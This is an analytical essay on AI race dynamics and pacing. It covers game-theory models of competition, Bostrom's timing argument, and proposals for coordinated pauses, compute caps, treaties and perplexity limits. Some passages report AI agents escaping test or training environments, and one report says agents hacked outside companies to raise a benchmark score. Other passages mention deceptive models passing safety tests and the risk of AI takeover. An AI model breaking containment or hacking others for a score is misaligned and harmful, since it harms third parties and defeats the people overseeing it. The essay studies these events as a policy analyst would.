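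Häggström suspected the paper of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that a person-affecting calculation implies this. He has some grounds for the suspicion, since the abstract states that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", while the conclusion denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy. He may also be right that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, but he had no survey evidence for this prediction.

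The calculation also treats immediate death as the worst possible result. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short forum summary, lists this among the paper's main weaknesses. People who would accept a gamble that risked a quick death might refuse it if a failed launch could leave them alive under a permanent tyranny or in lasting agony.

### Who gets the extra centuries?

Several commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years decided the result in advance. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, but said that his fuller models don't depend on it. He is right about very long lives. With a 3% discount rate, even a billion years of life would raise the limit on an immediate launch only from 44% to 45%. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be about 15%, so the important assumption is that it would cure ageing at all.

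The AI would also have to cure ageing for nearly everybody, and one commenter suggested that only billionaires might get the treatment. If one person in ten got it, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and any risk below 77% would be acceptable under the simple formula. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

Someone could also doubt that extra centuries of life are worth much. Bostrom considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. If that were true, the best delay would be significantly longer. He rejects the view because he thinks illness and loneliness are the main reasons people tire of old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent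 health.

### Cures without superintelligence

If medicine could end ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die because of a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who care about the sick to speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medical research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. They consider "now or never" a false choice, because humanity could still build superintelligence after learning how to do it safely.

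They also argue that haste wouldn't save the dying, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill them too. This argument depends on their belief that a launch today would almost certainly be fatal. Someone who thinks the risk of a fatal launch is 99% should reject an immediate launch even by Bostrom's simplest formula, but if the risk is 20%, most of the dying would gain from it.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might make sense, since most of them would live to see it. In one of his scenarios with a 50% launch risk, cutting death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 16 months to more than six years. He told commenters that today's brain preservation might already work but hardly anyone uses it,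 and that research on ageing has been slow.

A commenter rightly objects that he never estimated the chance of such breakthroughs. His main tables assume that none will come without superintelligence. If doctors could preserve and later revive even one in four of the people who die during a delay, the number of lives lost to the delay would fall by a quarter.

### What this adds to the fear of lost knowledge

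The original argument for haste becomes somewhat stronger if only people alive today count. A temporary collapse then matters too, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe for them even if their descendants recovered everything. Bostrom made this point in the comments. The relevant risk is then that of any collapse, about 0.2% a year in the middle estimate, rather than the 0.011% chance of permanent loss. But 0.2% is still only a quarter of the rate at which people already die, and many would survive a collapse. The risk of collapse therefore adds little to the case for haste for anyone already persuaded by the deaths from ageing.

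Bostrom's calculation gives weight to knowledge only where it helps people alive today. It gives none to rwallace's librarian, who is born centuries after they have all died. Anyone who wants to save knowledge for the librarian must count future people, and so can't use Bostrom's 97% figure. They would still count today's deaths against waiting, but they would also have to count the loss of every later generation if a launch failed.

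## Does competition leave a company or country any choice but to race?

Several companies and at least two governments each choose their own launch date, although the comparisons so far have treated it as a choice humanity makes together. Any of these companies or governments may speed up to get ahead of a rival. It can accept that waiting would be safer for everyone and still refuse to wait alone.

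### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the United States to race in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what AI could do. He pointed out that in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also argued that security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal whatever China's researchers hadn't invented. If he was right, someone would build superintelligence even if the United States held back, and American restraint would affect only who got it first.

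Aschenbrenner thought the main prize would be military. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that billions of automated researchers could do decades of weapons development in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive. The leading country might even defeat a nuclear power, if better sensors found every submarine and swarms of tiny drones disabled the missiles. A dictator who won could use obedient robot police to stay in power permanently.

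He also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still come first. He called the hope for a treaty "fanciful", since both sides would know that either might win everything by cheating for a few months.

American officials now make a shorter version of the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out both "brakes" and cooperation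 with China because the United States was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Aschenbrenner argues that a big lead lets a country slow down at the dangerous moment, but Trump treats the lead as a reason never to slow down. Trump's position makes sense only if the danger is small, and Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Voters who accept Aschenbrenner's view of the danger therefore can't assume that an American lead would make them any safer.

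### Two games

People who say that competition forces everyone to keep racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) expresses the racers' view with the payoffs below. Higher numbers are better, and your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

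Racing gets you a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if your rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if your rival races. Racing is better either way, and your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2 each. You would both get 3 if you both held back, but neither of you can reach that outcome by changing course alone.

The stag hunt looks similar but has a different solution. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry.

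| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now racing is better only if your rival races, so if both sides expect restraint, neither has any reason to cheat. The danger is that they race because they don't trust each other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think there is more than a one in three chance that your rival will hold back too.

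### How bad would a shared catastrophe have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, shows how one game turns into the other. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then loses control of the AI with probability q, which lowers both sides' payoffs by D. If both pause, each gets zero.

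Suppose W is 100 and D is 900, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Your average payoffs are then:

| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Only your rival builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5%, building alone beats pausing together, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than pausing together, and the race has become a stag hunt. The game changes when building against a rival who has paused stops being worthwhile, which happens at

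q = W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, that point is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the point is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the point is 1%.

The essay argued against a social media post by Hunter Ash, who had claimed that the nuclear stand-off can't serve as a model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can retaliate if attacked. Ash wrote that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, and that a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival's system is running. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives that figure only for someone who thinks human extinction is at most as bad as victory is good. The heads of Anthropic and xAI have both put the risk at 10% or more, so anyone who shares their estimate and thinks extinction is much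 worse than victory is good is in a stag hunt.

The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because it covers only the case where the rival has paused. Fear of losing still matters, because it raises how confident you must be that your rival will pause. At a 20% risk, pausing is the better bet if you are more than 44% confident. If losing were twice as bad, you would need to be 55% confident. The risk itself matters more, since at 12%, which is barely high enough for the game to be a stag hunt, you would need to be 81% confident. Ash's worry is therefore a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

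Both sides also have to see the same game. A government that believes the risk is 5% will build regardless of what its rival does. If the rival puts the risk at 20% but knows the first government will build, it should build too, because its payoff is −180 if it builds and −260 if it doesn't. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found something similar in a model of players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. Only the most reckless player's preferences determined which levels of danger were stable.

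A clear favourite may not want a joint pause. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning and the risk were 5%, racing would be worth 12 on average, compared with zero for pausing together. That would justify Trump's refusal to cooperate on the grounds that America is ahead. At a 20% risk, though, the same race would be worth −132, so a large lead makes racing attractive only to someone who also thinks the risk is low.

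One commenter added that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more than the essay assumes. The essay also leaves out what people lose while both sides pause, including the deaths that Bostrom counts. In the example with a 20% risk, building alone would become the better choice only if that loss were as bad as losing the race outright.

### Cutting corners to come first

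A race can be dangerous even if everyone in it wants to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

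A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

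s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies each choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table gives the risk of disaster in other cases, again with μ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
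| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column, and less enmity lowers it. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

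When all the teams know each other's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. In this model, Aschenbrenner was right that a lead allows more safety, and doubling the lead doubles the safety level. But halving the enmity has the same effect. A government could therefore make its own laboratories more careful by making defeat less frightening, for example with a believable promise to share the benefits.

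Teams in this model can't stop, and one of them always wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while watching each other. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

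The result depends on the average hazard of racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown, because either would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is unstable, because a leader does better by easing off for a while even if its rival never does. Between those limits, both racing and restraint are stable, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research would make restraint easier to sustain.

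In this second model, secrecy makes cheating more tempting, because a firm that can hide its newest system for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The teams in the 2013 model could use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating. Openness therefore helps when rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

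### Racing at a loss

A company might race to build AGI even if it expected winning to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In the model, as more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its budget on speed, and the risk of doom grows. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it.

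For example, suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the winner if it went well and −100 to every firm if it caused a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner's expected payoff is 40 − 60, or −20. A loser's is −60, because the catastrophe would hit it too. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, but each competing firm would rather win than lose to a rival. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda similarly argues that firms would suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well hope to win.

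This reasoning explains how a chief executive can sincerely warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology. It also depends on the belief that rivals will go ahead regardless. If each firm races only because the others do, all would gain by stopping together, and the race can continue without any of them being reckless or dishonest.

The number of firms also changes which policies work. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to caution. Relying on any single result would be risky, because in Polborn's earlier model the danger came from having at least two competitors, and additional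 ones made everyone less reckless.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how much competition speeds up AI development and raises its risk. It models three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. If they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If all three followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. In the model, the gap arises because each laboratory wants to win and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Averaging the results of two calculation methods, Gan attributed 65% of the extra risk to the contest itself.

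In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it achieves much less than a common rule would. A company can therefore choose not to race, and its choice has some effect on the others, but it can't get most of the safety benefit by itself.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They begin by accepting most of what racers believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a hostile owner would be a grave threat, and that rivals are likely to race.

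They argue first that racers worry about too few dangers. An AI might take over, but the people who control an obedient AI might also misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Rapid shocks could accumulate until society broke down, or people might gradually hand so much to machines that they lost control without any rebellion. Aligning AI directly addresses only the risk of takeover. If each of the five dangers had a 3% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

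Supporters of racing can answer that most of these dangers will exist anyway if China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country that races might convince its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they thought the real race hadn't started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That evidence is now more than a year old, and Trump's promise to keep America ahead is the kind of signal that could start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, which is an important concession.

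Racing also leaves less time for safety research and makes some of it less useful. Much safety work consists of testing for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test fails. Even if more powerful models help with the technical work, as advocates of haste argue, they will do little to speed up legislation, treaties or public debate.

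The best answer from those who favor racing is Aschenbrenner's, that a leader can hurry now and use its lead to work on safety later. OpenAI's record offers some evidence about whether competitors keep such promises. In 2023 it announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team the next year, reportedly without ever providing that share. A government under military pressure might find it even harder to stop racing.

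Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate anyone. If AI systems were numbered by ability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing the leading model, or could sabotage or bomb the data centre where it runs. Supporters of racing would reply that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few weeks could be the difference between level 15 and level 30. But a developer is also most likely to lose control of its AI during an explosion that fast, and it could not then use the AI to dominate others.

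Finally, they argue that countries have alternatives to racing. One is deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. This could give countries more time, but probably not indefinitely, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers work without huge, vulnerable data centres. Also, if developers made their systems hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and one side might fire them at a data centre because of a false report. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore unsure about deterrence and much prefer cooperation, with inspections and penalties for cheating.

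These arguments turn the first payoff table above into the second. The extra dangers lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. Doubts about domination lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. A racer who still values a solo victory at 4 would also be in a stag hunt if joint restraint is worth 5. A racer who accepts only the lower value for a joint race is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only a summary of the arguments' conclusions, so they give someone who thinks that China would cheat no new reason to reconsider.

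### How long does a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, object to the idea that AI development is a race. It has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when somebody got there. They argue that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission.

They also argue that knowledge about AI spreads so easily that a leader's advances help its rivals advance too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the model's success showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.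 Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its models, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

More recent estimates of the gap are similar. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best public ones. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead is probably longer.

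Such leads are uncomfortably short for Aschenbrenner's plan. He gave the example of a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion. That is twice as long as a three-month lead, and it might barely fit within a seven-month one.

Some technological leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and the machines that print the most advanced chips have been just as hard to copy. Both depend on tacit knowledge, enormous investment and specialised factories. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because it spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. A supporter of racing could reply that a government can block many of these routes, as Aschenbrenner wanted. But secrecy would make it harder for the public, or a rival, to check whether a project was safe.

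The case for racing is stronger if AI can rapidly improve itself, since even a three-month lead might then become enormous. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with progress limited by chips and electricity, which China can produce in quantity. Nobody knows which view is right. The winner gains little if leads stay short but could gain a great deal if they suddenly grow, though the leader would then have only weeks to notice that something was wrong.

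Leaks also weaken the claim that a rival will build strong AI anyway. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries will advance more slowly if the leader slows down. In an ideal version of Gan's model, where every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, no laboratory can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real leaks take months and are incomplete, so a laboratory can still get ahead by racing.

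### War before the finish

If a race for AI makes nuclear war more likely, racing could bring about the loss of knowledge that AI is supposed to prevent.

Those racing to build superintelligence say it would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. If so, every nuclear power that is falling behind has a motive to attack while its missiles still work. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains this using the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. War wastes lives and wealth, so both sides should prefer a bargain. But a country about to become overwhelmingly strong can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody will be able to punish it for breaking its word.

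Secrecy and haste make a bargain even harder to reach. Secrecy leaves each side knowing less about the other's weapons, and a country with a hidden advantage can't prove it without giving it away. Haste means leaders would be making decisions about technologies they had barely begun to understand.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how military AI could unsettle the nuclear balance even without superintelligence. Drones could attack command centres without crossing any clear nuclear threshold. Better analysis of intelligence could reveal where submarines and mobile missiles are. Even a false belief that the enemy could do this might lead a government to keep its weapons ready to fire at the first warning. Faster decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other.

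Aschenbrenner would answer that a close race is dangerous, while a comfortable lead would discourage attack. That might be true once the leader was far ahead, but to get there it would have to pass through a period when its rival could see defeat coming and still had a working arsenal. AI might also reduce the risk of war by improving inspections or helping with negotiations, but people would have to trust those tools first, and the weapons may well come sooner.

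The essay on nuclear war suggests, as a crude starting point, that rapid AI progress might be equally likely to make war ten times more probable or ten times less probable. On average, these possibilities multiply the yearly risk by about five rather than cancelling out, because a small risk can rise much further than it can fall.

Suppose that racing raised the yearly chance of all-out nuclear war from the 0.5% assumed earlier to 2.5% for five years. The chance of war over those years would rise from 2.5% to about 12%. With the same middle values for collapse and recovery as before, this increase adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of collapse and a little over 0.09 points to the chance of permanent loss of knowledge. At its middle estimate, the background hazard takes more than eight years to add that much risk of permanent loss. Racing would therefore have to bring strong AI forward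 by more than eight years to offset the added risk from war, before counting any increase in launch risk.

The essay predicts that most technological progress would survive a nuclear war, but that the remaining powers would be more fearful and hostile. They would have stronger reasons to rush to build powerful AI and less patience for making it safe.

Racers still have one argument that bears directly on knowledge, which is that a victorious dictatorship might suppress inquiry everywhere and forever. That would be the permanent stagnation rwallace feared. Aschenbrenner values democracy partly because free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy has the lead, but a weaker reason to want anyone to win completely. A decisive victory, even by a democracy, would end the rivalry between states that rwallace credited for Europe's progress,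 and the world would depend on the winner never faltering.

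## Can AI development be slowed by agreement, and at what cost?

Even rivals who would all prefer to slow down together need a way to know that the others are doing so. An agreement to slow AI therefore has to limit something that outsiders can measure and cheaters can't easily hide. The main proposals differ in what they limit.

| Design | Who must join | What it measures | What might expose a cheat | Cost of slowing alone |
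|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause triggered by dangerous abilities | Every leading developer | Results of safety tests | Outside auditors repeating the tests | Rivals carry on with similar work |
| Cap on computing power | Every country with large data centres | Calculations used in training | Chip records, electricity use | Rivals train bigger models |
| Treaty with inspections | The United States and China, then others | Chips, data centres, research | Inspectors, satellites, informers | A rival may gain a military lead |
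| Limits agreed among companies | A handful of laboratories | Test scores, or how well models predict text | Evaluators working inside each company | Lost customers and a lost lead |

### Stopping when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers pause when a test reveals that a model has a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. The model's developer would stop the work that led to that ability and tell the other developers, who would stop similar work. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities.

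If only the company that reported a failure had to stop, it would fall behind its rivals for being honest, which would give it a reason not to test thoroughly. Requiring every company to stop removes some of that disadvantage, but it also gives each company a reason to dispute its rivals' results. An independent party therefore has to run the tests, and a deceptive model might still pass them.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had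 happened to it, but no agreement required any of them to stop.

### Counting calculations

A cap on computing power limits the number of calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, in a data centre that would be very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 for the same period, and these would fit in a small warehouse. A high cap is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one.

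A high cap may not restrain anybody. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that advanced the frontier of what AI could do at the time.

Better training methods also make any fixed cap weaker over time. If they cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after four years about 360 chips could do the work of 29,000. The cap would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller computing sites. A country that imposed a cap alone would risk driving its largest training runs abroad.

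### A treaty with inspectors

The most detailed plan to stop the race is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence but let people keep using today's safe applications.

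Chips are easier to control than research, because few factories can make advanced ones and inspectors could track each new chip from the factory. Finding all the chips already sold would be harder. Controlling research is harder still, since a better training method may fit on a few pages. The draft relies on legal bans and several kinds of verification, but to enforce them governments would have to watch researchers as well as machines.

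Bostrom describes a smaller deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous systems, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. It is easier to check whether a data centre is idle than to find out what it is computing. A short halt also leaves little time to build a secret data centre.

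Altman has suggested a permanent international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the agency began policing civilian nuclear energy in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building up their arsenals. This precedent shows that enemies can accept common rules, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up the technology they most want for war.

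In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This is an argument against pausing alone, and it wouldn't apply to a treaty that also made China pause, if inspections worked.

### Limits among the laboratories

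Five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California hoped that companies might be able to act sooner than governments. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they urged the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for such a framework in November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next, its average error, or loss, over N pieces is

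L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Unlike a cap on calculations, this measure reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to computing power for that reason, but was not sure it was the right measure.

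Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

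Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss, he argued, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. He also thought companies could easily game the measure, for instance by leaving out of pretraining the kind of text used in the test, so that a model scored worse than its ability warranted.

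Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of finished models and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, since each is harder to game when evaluators can compare it with the others.

The limits would also have to cover models that companies don't release. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is significantly more capable than the company's best public model. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Evaluators could notice a hidden training run or a false score, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also end their access.

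Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Until then, a leading company can slow down alone and use some of its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. In September, an agent broke out of one of OpenAI's training environments, and the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin reports that OpenAI says this came at "a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei has also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

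### What governments and staff did in 2026

At the start of 2026, the American government opposed international control of AI. At a summit in India that February, its delegation promoted the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In June the US government showed how quickly it could restrain an AI company. On 12 June, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and adds that OpenAI had to delay and restrict GPT-5.6. So the government doesn't need a new treaty to keep a model off the market. But withdrawing a finished model is much easier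 than limiting the training of the next one, and the order placed no limit on China.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It called for the ability to slow down but not yet for a slowdown, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign it.

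Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures from that evening:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind laboratory | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, but not signing is weak evidence of disagreement. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. One signatory, OpenAI's Dean Ball, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text played down the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large.

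Two months later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The audits could later help to verify a limit, but the accord covers how companies proceed and does little to slow them down.

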